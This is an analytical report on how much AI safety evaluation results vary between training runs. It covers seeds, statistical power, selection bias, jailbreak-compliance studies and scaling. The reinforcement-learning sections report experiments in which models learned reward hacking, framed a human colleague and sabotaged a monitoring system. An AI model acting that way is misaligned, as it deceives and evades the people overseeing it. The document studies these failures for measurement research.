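With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes takes about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference takes about 40. Developers could not afford either number of runs. For the 900-prompt test described earlier, run-to-run spread and measurement noise give a combined standard deviation of 3.2 points, so detecting a 4-point difference between two safety-training methods would take about 14 runs of each.

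Rare flaws take even more runs to detect. Suppose 5% of a recipe's runs produce a model with some dangerous tendency, and the developer has a perfect test for it. The developer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed model, and few developers could train their largest model that many times. If a developer trains three models and none is flawed, the true share of flawed runs could still be as high as 63%, at the same level of confidence.

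### Repeating only part of the training

Cheaper designs repeat one stage, or repeat every stage on a smaller model. Each leaves part of the spread at full size unmeasured.

| What the developer repeats | What it measures | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training, from one base model | Post-training variance for that base model | All the pretraining variance |
| The end of pretraining, and then post-training | Post-training variance, and pretraining variance that arises after the branch point | Pretraining variance that arises before the branch point |
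| The whole recipe, on a small model | Both variances at the small size | Both variances at the large size |

Post-training is the easiest stage to repeat within an existing budget. Epoch assumed that the additional training for OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models took between 1 and 30% of the base model's compute, although the share may be higher now. *HARC* (2026) repeated training for its new safety method with three seeds and found that the method's resistance to attacks was stable on one of the models used. It trained each rival method with a single seed.

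Repeating only one side of a comparison has limited benefit. If both methods have the same spread, three runs of the new method and one of its rival reduce the error in the difference by 18% compared with one run of each. Unlimited runs of the new method would reduce it by only 29%, because the error from the rival's single run would remain.

The variance from pretraining is probably too large to ignore. Chang and colleagues attribute 32% of the variance in jailbreak compliance to the base model within its data recipe, 19% to the post-training seed, and the rest to the data. Post-training seeds therefore account for about 37% of the variance between runs of one recipe, so a developer that repeated only post-training would see about 61% of the full standard deviation. If the same split applies to their error of 3.44 points for a single model, three post-training runs on one base model would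 reduce the error to about 3.0 points, and unlimited post-training runs would reduce it to 2.7. Three pretraining runs would reduce it to 1.99.

The best mix depends on prices as well as variances. For a fixed budget, the error in the recipe average is smallest when

post-training runs per base model = √((post-training variance ÷ pretraining variance) × (cost of pretraining ÷ cost of post-training))

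If post-training costs 1 to 30% as much as pretraining, the variances from Chang and colleagues imply that the best number of post-training runs per base model is between about 1.4 and 7.7. A developer that can afford several base models should therefore post-train each of them a few times, rather than repeat post-training on only one. The variance estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 16 to 59% for the base model's share.

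### Branching late in pretraining

A developer can measure part of the pretraining term by saving a snapshot near the end of pretraining and finishing the run from it several times. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models and training data, has done this with OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that the model first trains on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training, during which the size of the training steps shrinks to zero. Ai2 released three versions of the model from this stage, each trained on the same data in a different order. Each additional branch used about 1.2% as many tokens as a complete run.

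Two branches that split late in training can have almost the same average score but different strengths. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) put a model with 2 billion parameters through mid-training twice, with different data orders. The two branches averaged 49.49 and 49.55 over a range of ability tests, but one was stronger at general knowledge and the other at mathematics and code. In the project's main experiment, which used another model, the branch that led after mid-training no longer led after fine-tuning.

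Testing branches before post-training could therefore mislead, and Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, show that safety scores can too. They took a snapshot of OLMo 2 1B after 49 billion tokens and trained six copies on 500 million more, using a different kind of text for each. After identical fine-tuning, the branches scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

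The next stage trained all the branches on the same examples of preferred and rejected answers, which made them less likely to refuse harmful requests. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the branch that had finished on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had finished on safety-related text. The difference was 8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across three seeds for the later stages. Lu and colleagues changed the text itself, not just its order, so the 8.2 points don't estimate run-to-run spread. But the experiment shows that a developer has to put each branch through all of post-training before comparing their safety.

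It is unclear how much of the pretraining variance late branches capture. They share all the training before the snapshot, and Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances matter most at the very start of training. Lu and colleagues found that the effect of the final text shrank almost to nothing when that text made up only a few hundredths of a percent of the training so far. However, Summers and Dinneen found that small networks varied almost as much when random differences began a tenth of the way through training as when they began at the start, though a branch that starts 99% of the way through has much less time to diverge.

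Many developers could collect this evidence at little extra cost. Ai2 chose data for *Olmo 3* (2025) partly by training short branches of 5 to 10 billion tokens on candidate datasets and comparing them with a branch trained on web text alone. It also ran 100-billion-token trials of complete mixtures and fine-tuned the resulting models. Because these branches differ in their data, comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of chance. Repeating the web-only branch with a few different seeds would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

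### Repeating the whole recipe on a small model

Small models are cheap enough to train repeatedly from scratch. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, changing only the starting weights and using about 15,000 chip-hours for each. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch assumed for a newer chip, all ten would cost between $225,000 and $450,000, about a thousandth of the cost of one GPT-4.5 run. Ten runs are enough to estimate the spread to within a factor of about two.

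A developer could combine these small runs with post-training repeats on its largest base model. Suppose post-training produces 61% of the total standard deviation in the small runs, as it did in Chang and colleagues' results. If repeated post-training of the large model gives a spread of 1 point, the estimate for the full recipe is 1 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6 points. This assumes that the ratio between the two stages is the same for small and large models. That is a weaker assumption than that the spread itself is the same, but it is still untested on frontier models.

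### Averaging several runs

Developers that already train several seeds usually do it to get a better model. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 averaged the weights of several branches, a method called model souping. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is the average of three branches mid-trained on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions are each the average of four branches, three trained on 100 billion tokens and one on 300 billion. In tests on six data mixtures, the average always matched or beat the best single branch.

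This weakens the objection that repeat runs take the place of training better models, at least when the runs branch off late in training. The developer gets a better model, and if it also post-trains and tests each branch, it can estimate part of the spread.

OLMo's late branches also seem to stay fairly close together, since their averages perform well, and Kwok and colleagues used this kind of blending to test whether runs had separated. Complete pretraining runs probably would separate, because changing a single weight at the start was enough to separate runs in those experiments. The spread among late branches is therefore likely to understate the spread among complete runs.

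The averaged model is also a new set of weights with its own safety score. The scores of three branches can't show how much such averages vary. To measure that directly, the developer would have to build several averages, each from different branches.

### Picking the best run

A developer with several finished models could release the one with the best safety score. This makes the release safer on average but also biases the published score upward, because the top-scoring model is likely to be both better than average and lucky in the test.

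For bell curves, the average exaggeration of the winner's true score is

*c* × noise variance ÷ √(run-to-run variance + noise variance)

where *c* is 0.85 for the best of three models and 1.54 for the best of ten. Suppose a recipe's models refuse 90% of harmful requests on average, with a spread of 3 points. If the developer tests three models on 900 prompts, the noise is 1 point, and the best will score about 92.7% on average, against a true rate of 92.4%. With only 100 prompts, the noise is 3 points. The best will then score 93.6% on average and have a true rate of 91.8%, so half of its apparent advantage is luck. In Jordan's image classifiers, nearly all of it was.

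Developers can avoid this problem for the released model by choosing it with one set of prompts and measuring it with another. Chang and colleagues took a similar precaution when they looked for the prompts that most often got a model to comply. They chose those prompts using half of the model's answers and calculated its compliance from the other half, so that chance variation in the answers used for selection wouldn't also inflate the result.

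Retesting the winning model on new prompts doesn't make it representative of its recipe. In the 900-prompt example, the winner's true refusal rate is on average 2.4 points above the recipe average, and even a perfect test wouldn't remove that difference. Comparing the winner's score with a single run of another method credits the recipe with a gain that came from choosing among three runs. To estimate the recipe average, the developer has to include the scores of the two rejected models.

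## How far safety results differ between runs

Researchers have measured how much safety results vary between runs at three stages of training, almost always with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Some differences were too small to matter, while others exceeded 25 percentage points on a single test.

### Pretraining

Chang and colleagues appear to be the first to measure safety across repeats of whole pretraining runs. They took 75 base models, three for each of 25 data recipes, from Ai2's public DataDecide collection. Each model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Another language model then judged the 150 resulting models' 9.6 million answers to 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

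The recipe, the run and the post-training seed had different relative effects on *which* prompts a model fails on and *how often* it fails. The table below covers the first of these. A prompt is "reliable" if it gets a model to comply at least nine times in ten. The last column looks at pairs of attack templates where one beat the other by 10 to 20 points on one model, and gives the share of cases in which the order reversed on the other model.

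| What two models share | Correlation between their weak spots | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model | Template rankings that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run. The order in the table held for all 25 recipes.

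Part of the 0.811 correlation comes from the prompts, because nearly all the models refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest templates. For the 1,212 prompts built from templates, Chang and colleagues estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both effects. The residuals correlated at 0.946 between models with the same base model, 0.421 between different runs of one recipe, and 0.365 between recipes.

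The remaining pattern is distinctive enough to identify a run. The researchers used a model's results on all the prompts to pick out the other model built on the same base model from 75 candidates, and they were right every time. With only 50 random prompts, they were right 98% of the time. They were much less successful at identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run, which they did for 24 of 50 models.

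Developers often use tests like these to find a model's worst weaknesses. The most effective of the 91 templates stayed the same in 67% of pairs when the post-training seed changed, but in only 27% of pairs after a new pretraining run. A developer that retrained its model would therefore need to search for weaknesses again. However, the differences were rarely extreme. Between two runs of one recipe, only about 0.2% of prompts worked at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on the other. The most effective 10% of prompts on one model were about 93% as effective on a model from another run.

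### How often a model fails

The recipe seems to matter more for the overall compliance rate. After correction for the judge's errors, the recipe accounts for 49% of the variance between models, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. However, the interval for the recipe's share is wide, from 12% to 70%.

By the judge's uncorrected count, the standard deviation was 3.5 points between recipes, 2.7 between pretraining runs, 2.1 between post-training seeds and 0.15 between samples of answers. The last three combine to give an error of 3.44 points when a recipe is judged by one model. Almost none of that error comes from sampling, so drawing more answers would barely have reduced it.

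Suppose a researcher compares two data recipes using one model of each. The error in the difference is

√(3.44² + 3.44²) = 4.9 points

The true averages of two recipes also typically differ by about 4.9 points (3.5 × √2), so the error is as large as the difference being measured. If both follow bell curves, about a quarter of such comparisons should put the recipes in the wrong order. Chang and colleagues tried every possible comparison of single models and found that 23.4% disagreed with the order given by the averages of all six models per recipe. The real figure may be slightly higher, because those averages included the models being compared.

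Most of the mistakes came from pairs of recipes with similar averages. When the averages were less than a point apart, comparing one model from each recipe gave the wrong order 45% of the time. The error rate was 14.8% for recipes at least 2 points apart and 0.6% for recipes at least 8 points apart. Using three pretraining runs of each recipe would lower the overall error rate to about 16%, according to the same bell-curve calculation.

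### How much the judge matters

The automatic judge often labelled refusals as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled 400 answers from the 150 models without seeing the judge's labels. Only 53% of the answers the judge had counted as compliance really were, although it caught 98% of the real cases. The order of the recipes would stay the same if the judge inflated every model's rate by the same factor, but the audit had only about 16 answers per recipe, too few to show whether it did.

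The result about which prompts fail holds up fairly well when people label the answers. The same two researchers labelled another 1,200 answers from four models. In their labels, the correlation between models with the same base model was 0.156 higher than the correlation between models from different runs. The judge's labels on the same answers gave a difference of 0.203. The interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

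The split between recipe and run is much less certain, because it changes with the judge and the kind of prompt. These figures are uncorrected, so the first row differs slightly from the 49, 32 and 19% above.

| Test | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed | Error from using one model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, main judge | 51% | 31% | 18% | 3.44 |
| Jailbreaks, second judge | 23% | 49% | 28% | 3.02 |
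| Harmless prompts, main judge | 12% | 72% | 16% | 4.51 |

With the second judge, the pretraining run accounts for more of the variance than the recipe does. There is no strong reason to prefer the main judge. In an audit of a related set of models, the second judge agreed with human labels slightly more often than the main judge did, and it was right in about 60% of the cases where the two judges disagreed.

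One unusual recipe also has a large influence on this result. Its models complied with 66% of jailbreaks according to the main judge, while the averages for the other 24 recipes ranged from 46 to 58%. Leaving it out of the published averages lowers the standard deviation between recipes from 3.5 to about 2.1 points. If the spread within recipes stays the same, the recipe's share of the variance then falls to roughly 28%, below the pretraining run's. I therefore consider it plausible, but not established by this one dataset, that the recipe affects how often a model fails more than the pretraining run does.

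The row for harmless prompts shows how often models refuse requests they should answer. This rate varied more between runs than jailbreak compliance did, and it hardly depended on the data. A developer that compared two pretraining datasets on this score, using one model for each, would mostly be measuring random variation between runs.

### A change that is larger than the spread

All 25 recipes used the same safety training, so these comparisons don't show how the run-to-run spread compares with the effect of changing that training. In a smaller test of that effect, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety fine-tuning examples in one data recipe with the same number from other public sources and changed nothing else. Jailbreak compliance, as scored by the judge, fell from 49% to 25%, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

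The true fall was probably smaller. Human labels suggest that about 76% of the judge's compliance labels were right for the new models, compared with about half in the main study. Correcting both rates would put the fall nearer 7 points, from about 26% to 19%. On the corrected scale, run-to-run variation would add 2.6 points of error to a comparison of single models, so one run of each version would usually be enough to detect a 7-point change, but not the smaller differences between most of the pretraining datasets.

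Changing the safety data also changed which prompts worked. Results for two models built on the same base model but trained on different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, far below the 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs that shared safety data. The researchers had predicted a correlation above 0.811, and they now limit their claim about the importance of the pretraining run to models with the same post-training data.

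### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that much smaller teams can repeat it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers affects a model's safety. They used two open models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and two datasets with the safety-related questions removed. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset with five seeds, for five passes through the data, and saved a snapshot after every pass. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils.

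The difference between seeds was largest after four passes through one dataset for the smaller model, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. It refused 27% of unsafe requests in the first run and 18% in the second, so someone who had trained it only once would have reported just one of those figures.

Some of that 9-point gap is probably measurement noise, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 prompts and a score near 0.78, this noise has a standard deviation of up to 2 points, so the best and worst scores of five equally safe models would typically differ by up to 4.6 points. Noise alone would produce a 9-point gap in about 1% of such comparisons, but Fraser and colleagues had 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, and this was the widest gap among them. After subtracting the noise, this gap implies a standard deviation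 between runs of about 3.3 points, and the typical figure across all the combinations is probably smaller.

Fraser and colleagues also separated sampling noise from variation between seeds. When they tested one fine-tuned model five times, its scores differed noticeably. Larsen measured the same kind of noise in models that had not been retrained. In Fraser and colleagues' tests, models from different seeds still differed when the temperature was set to zero, which removes sampling noise.

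Some conclusions don't depend on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case tested. Raising the temperature made the smaller model more harmful on average, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

*DACE* (2026) compares two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model to resist attacks, using three seeds of each. The main differences in safety were 10 to 100 times the standard deviation between seeds, while differences in answering harmless requests and following instructions were indistinguishable from noise. With only three runs of each, the true standard deviation could be about six times the estimate, but a difference of ten estimated standard deviations would still be about two standard errors.

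Many teams don't repeat training. *SHARD* (2026) describes a safety-training method tested on seven models. Retraining them with several seeds was too expensive, so the researchers instead sampled five sets of answers from two of the trained models. They acknowledge that this doesn't replace retraining.

### Reinforcement learning

The largest differences so far come from experiments on reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks could also start to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

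In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an attempt to reproduce the result with open models. They first trained models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing ways to cheat. They then trained them with reinforcement learning on programming problems where those cheats worked, using two seeds per model. In a second setting, which they ran by accident, the prompts during reinforcement learning also described the cheats.

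One of their tests gives a model the chance to frame a human colleague. The table shows how often two versions of the open model Olmo did so, and their average misalignment across all the tests.

| Model and setting | Framed the colleague, seeds 1 and 2 | Average misalignment, seeds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents only | 65% and 39% | 12.8% and 10.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompts | 44% and 71% | 10.1% and 14.8% |
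| Olmo 32B, documents only | 25% and 15% | 6.3% and 5.7% |

The percentages are whole numbers, which suggests about 100 transcripts per model. If so, each difference for the 7B model has a standard error of about 7 points from measurement noise, and the gaps of 26 and 27 points are almost certainly real differences between the trained models. The 10-point gap for the 32B model could be noise. On another test, where models could sabotage a system meant to monitor them, the 32B model's two seeds ranked in the opposite order, at 9% and 15%, so their averages across tests are almost equal.

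If runs vary equally in both settings, the two pairs of 7B runs give a standard deviation of about 19 points, with a 95% interval that starts near 10. This is several times the spread that Chang and colleagues found for jailbreak compliance. Part of the difference may come from when the models were measured. For most runs, Golechha and colleagues hand-picked a snapshot from just after the model's cheating rate reached its peak, and misalignment can change quickly at that point in training.

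The setting matters at least as much as the seed. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two other open models on varied coding tasks that made cheating possible. Both learned to cheat and went on to cheat on new kinds of tasks, but neither became severely misaligned.

### Comparing several runs

Later in 2026, Jose and Stastny ran a similar experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and enough repeats to compare training methods. Earlier work had found that telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable can stop it from becoming misaligned more broadly. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could get the same protection by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable.

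The documents made the problem worse. After reinforcement learning, the four runs that had started from the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them.

Since the ranges don't overlap, any pair of runs would have given the right order. But the measured effect could have been as small as 0.01 or as large as 0.30, depending on which two runs a researcher had.

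To test whether chance could explain the separation, Jose and Stastny used a permutation test. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into a group of four and a group of five. If the documents made no difference, each division would be equally likely. The actual division produced a larger difference between the group averages than any other, so

p = 1 ÷ 126 = 0.008

This is the smallest p-value the test can give with four runs in one group and five in the other. With three runs of each method, there are only 20 ways to divide the runs, and the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. Even complete separation between the groups would miss the usual 0.05 threshold. Tests that assume a bell curve can give lower p-values, but those are valid only if the assumption is right.

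All four runs also seem to have started from a single document-trained model, so they repeat the reinforcement learning but not the training on documents. The small p-value is therefore good evidence that this particular model leads to worse outcomes, but weaker evidence that another model trained on the same documents would.

Repeated runs may also help explain a disagreement between the two teams. Jose and Stastny found that permitting cheating in the prompt reduced misalignment, whereas Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit. Their highest rates on two tests came from prompts that permitted cheating. But Golechha and colleagues trained only one model with each version of the prompt. If seeds alone can change the result on one of those tests by more than 25 points, six single runs can't show whether the prompts work. The two teams also used different models, so chance may not fully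 explain the disagreement.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

If a researcher tests two models with 100 transcripts each, the 200 transcripts are independent evidence about those two models but not about the training method, because all the transcripts from one model were affected by whatever happened in that model's training run.

In the first pair of Olmo 7B runs, one model framed the colleague in 65% of its transcripts and the other in 39%. Pooling their 200 transcripts gives a rate of 52%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The 95% interval, about 45 to 59%, looks precise but contains neither model's rate. If we instead treat each run as one observation, the average is still 52%, but its standard error is 13 points. With only two observations, the 95% interval covers every possible rate from 0 to 100%.

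The wide interval is the right one for a claim about the training method. Sampling 10,000 more transcripts from the same two models would narrow the pooled interval to about a point but leave the wide one almost unchanged. A third training run would narrow the wide interval far more.

The error bars in Jose and Stastny's main chart are based on transcripts pooled across runs. They note in an appendix that such error bars can understate the variation between runs, and they repeat the analysis with one score per run. Their conclusion still held under this stricter test, partly because they had planned for several runs of each method. The test can't be done for the many published comparisons that have only one run per method.

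### The shape of the spread

The ranges and standard deviations used so far describe the spread well when most runs are close to the average, with fewer further out on both sides, but they can mislead if runs fall into separate groups.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case of results differing between runs. They trained 100 very small models, called agents, to move through a maze, and rewarded them only for reaching a yellow line. The agents differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They then offered each agent a new choice, between a line of another colour and a yellow gem.

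When the line was red, most agents went for the gem, as if they had learned to seek yellow things. When the line was green, many agents went for the line, while others still went for the gem. Most agents in both groups remained good at the task. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. The agents were equally capable but had learned different goals, and the training reward could not have distinguished those goals because both lead to the yellow line.

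The explanation seems to be that computers store yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for either colour. An agent that happened to look for green would treat a green line as its goal, which looks like a preference for shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a red and a green line explained about 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the yellow gem, so something besides colour was also involved.

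The average and standard deviation would not reveal a split like this. Suppose half the agents choose the line 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. The average is 50% and the standard deviation is 30 points, although no agent scores near 50%. A population spread evenly from 0 to 100% would have the same average and almost the same standard deviation.

If safety scores fall into two groups, a few repeat runs could all come from the better one. Suppose 80% of the models trained with a recipe refuse 95% of harmful requests and the other 20% refuse only 60%. The average is 88%, and the standard deviation is 14 points. A developer who trains three models has a 51% chance of getting three that refuse 95%, and would then measure almost no spread. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, three runs would have only about a 0.5% chance of a measured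 standard deviation below 1 point. The usual intervals calculated from a few runs assume a bell curve, so they would be badly wrong here.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models' scores on some tests of ability were bimodal across seeds, meaning that they clustered around two separate values. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied small models from Pythia, an open research family, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. It links the split to particular attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model draws on. A model's performance on a task jumps when it learns the patterns the task needs, and the timing depends on chance. Two runs that stop at the same point can therefore produce models with very different abilities.

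Neither study tested safety, and the jailbreak results show no obvious sign of separate groups. The 150 models that Chang and colleagues trained all had compliance rates between 21% and 36% after correction for the judge's errors. If none of 75 pretraining runs falls into a much worse group, that group probably contains less than 4% of runs, assuming that the recipes are equally likely to produce such a failure. But a model can easily have a normal average over thousands of prompts and still fail seriously on a few of them.

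Rare outliers are even harder to rule out. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. They found it by searching the results for anything unusual, and a search that large will nearly always turn up something. But the difference in behaviour is real: it was measured over 1,000 mazes and came from the seed alone. A developer would need to train about 1,500 models to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears in one run out of 512.

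## Whether the spread in small models holds for the largest ones

Chang and colleagues tested models with 1 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest open models have more than 600 billion. The spread among small runs is useful to a frontier developer only if large models vary by the same amount, or by an amount the developer can work out from the small ones.

In the 900-prompt example, measurement noise of 1 point and a seed-to-seed spread of 3 points gave an error of 3.2 points when one model was used to represent its recipe. If the spread shrank to 0.3 points at frontier size, the error would fall to 1.04 points, and a second run would be almost pointless. If the spread stayed at 3 points, the error would still be 3.2 points, the same as for a small model.

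### Do larger models make the same predictions?

Pretraining pushes a model's predictions towards the actual frequencies of words in its training text. Two models that matched those frequencies perfectly would make identical predictions, whatever their seeds. Larger models match them more closely, so runs with different seeds might differ less.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this on Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using five seeds at each size. At 4,662 points in a collection of text, they compared the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

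divergence = sum over all tokens of *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities for the same token. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly and grows as they disagree more.

The runs went through four phases. For the first 16 of 143,000 training steps, the models gave every token nearly the same probability and hardly changed. They then became more alike until about step 256, as they all learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged, because each began to use the preceding words in its own way. After that they slowly converged again, the larger models faster than the smaller ones. The smallest models hardly reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had started. Every model's error at predicting text fell throughout, so runs can all improve while becoming less alike.

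These results support convergence, but the largest model had 410 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the biggest open models.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the five that already existed, giving ten at each of five sizes. Accuracy on ordinary tests was mostly consistent across seeds, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, where the training error spiked and accuracy suddenly dropped. The statistics of those two runs' weights had departed from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell. But these statistics couldn't reliably predict a run's final performance until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, so a developer couldn't have saved much computation by stopping a bad run early.

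Both outliers were at the largest size. If every run had been equally likely to go wrong, the chance of both being at that size would have been 3.7% (10/50 × 9/49). This is weak evidence that larger runs are less stable, because nobody chose the comparison in advance. A developer would probably notice a spike in the training error and fix it, so an outlier that trains normally but behaves badly is more worrying for safety.

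Fehlauer and colleagues included one of the two outliers in their five runs at that size, so their figures may understate how much ordinary runs converge. But runs with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual test answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The slow reconvergence in predictions apparently didn't make the models choose the same answers more often.

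There is also indirect evidence from much larger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If models from different recipes are becoming more alike, repeat runs of one recipe may be too. But different developers' models could make the same mistakes because they learned from the same public text, and sharing that text wouldn't reduce the differences that chance causes between runs of one recipe.

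### Ten runs at 7 billion parameters

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each, changing only the starting weights. The table shows how much their final scores varied. The last column is calculated from the upper limit given earlier for independent questions.

| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across runs (points) | Limit if questions are independent (points) |
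|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge), answers written out | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 2.53 |
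| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| MMLU, answers chosen by letter | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The spread matters more here than the scores, which are outdated. The runs were short, at 210 billion tokens, and a 70-billion-parameter model of the time already scored 78.7% on the lettered version of MMLU. In the first seven rows, the spread stays within the limit for independent questions, so these runs behaved much like Jordan's image classifiers. By contrast, the spread Chang and colleagues found on jailbreaks was about four times the corresponding limit.

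The last row is different because the models were guessing. A model that guesses may favour one letter, which would shift its results on many questions at once. But guessing doesn't explain every exception. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the spread averaged 0.87 points during training, above a limit of about 0.56.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports a much less reassuring result for smaller models. Accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, even when only the starting weights changed. HellaSwag scores were relatively stable, though, as they were at 7 billion parameters. The difference between the two projects' results could come from model size or from their different data and tests.

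Madaan and colleagues found that ability scores can be very stable at 7 billion parameters. They didn't test safety, so their results don't show whether refusals would be stable too.

### Jailbreaks at three sizes

Chang and colleagues do have safety results at more than one model size. The table gives their correlations between models' weak spots. The last column is the extra agreement from sharing a pretraining run, which would be zero if every run produced the same weak spots.

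| Parameters | Same base model | Different pretraining runs | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 (0.189 to 0.218) |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 (0.198 to 0.224) |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 (0.160 to 0.183) |

The difference is smallest for the largest models, but it rises with model size before it falls. The intervals also account only for the choice of prompts, and each size had just three pretraining runs. At 1 billion parameters, agreement between pairs of runs ranged from 0.793 to 0.833, a range as wide as the whole drop from 0.211 to 0.171.

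Extrapolations from these figures depend heavily on which model sizes are used. If the difference falls by a fixed amount each time the model grows by a fixed factor, a line through the last two sizes reaches zero at about 170 billion parameters, which would eliminate the problem for many frontier models. A line through the first and last sizes reaches zero at roughly 19 trillion.

Even a clear decline would concern only *which* jailbreaks work, not how often a model complies overall.

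### Abilities that only some runs learn

The spread may not change steadily with model size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of seeds on tasks such as adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could do the task and one that couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

Suppose runs that learn a task score 90% and the others score 10%. If a share *s* of runs learn it, then

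standard deviation between runs = 80 points × √(*s*(1 − *s*))

If successful runs score 80 points higher than failed ones, the standard deviation across seeds is 8 points when 1% of runs succeed, 40 points when half do, and 8 points again when 99% do. The spread is therefore greatest at the model sizes where about half of runs succeed. A developer that measured it in much smaller models would find almost none and might wrongly expect none in a larger model, while one that measured it at the peak might wrongly expect a large spread in a larger model.

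Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. To avoid repeating pretraining, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, an open model, 80 times. They then trained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into two groups, and one group scored near zero because it never learned the required answer format. All the 1.5-billion-parameter copies learned it, but they also split when the mixture contained fewer questions. The loss on the training text showed no such split, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed it.

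A large enough model may learn any given ability reliably across runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that some of the smallest Pythia models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all ten runs did at 160 and at 410 million parameters. But frontier developers build larger models partly to gain new abilities, and those models will be close to the minimum size needed to learn some of them reliably. Tests for dangerous capabilities look for this kind of ability.

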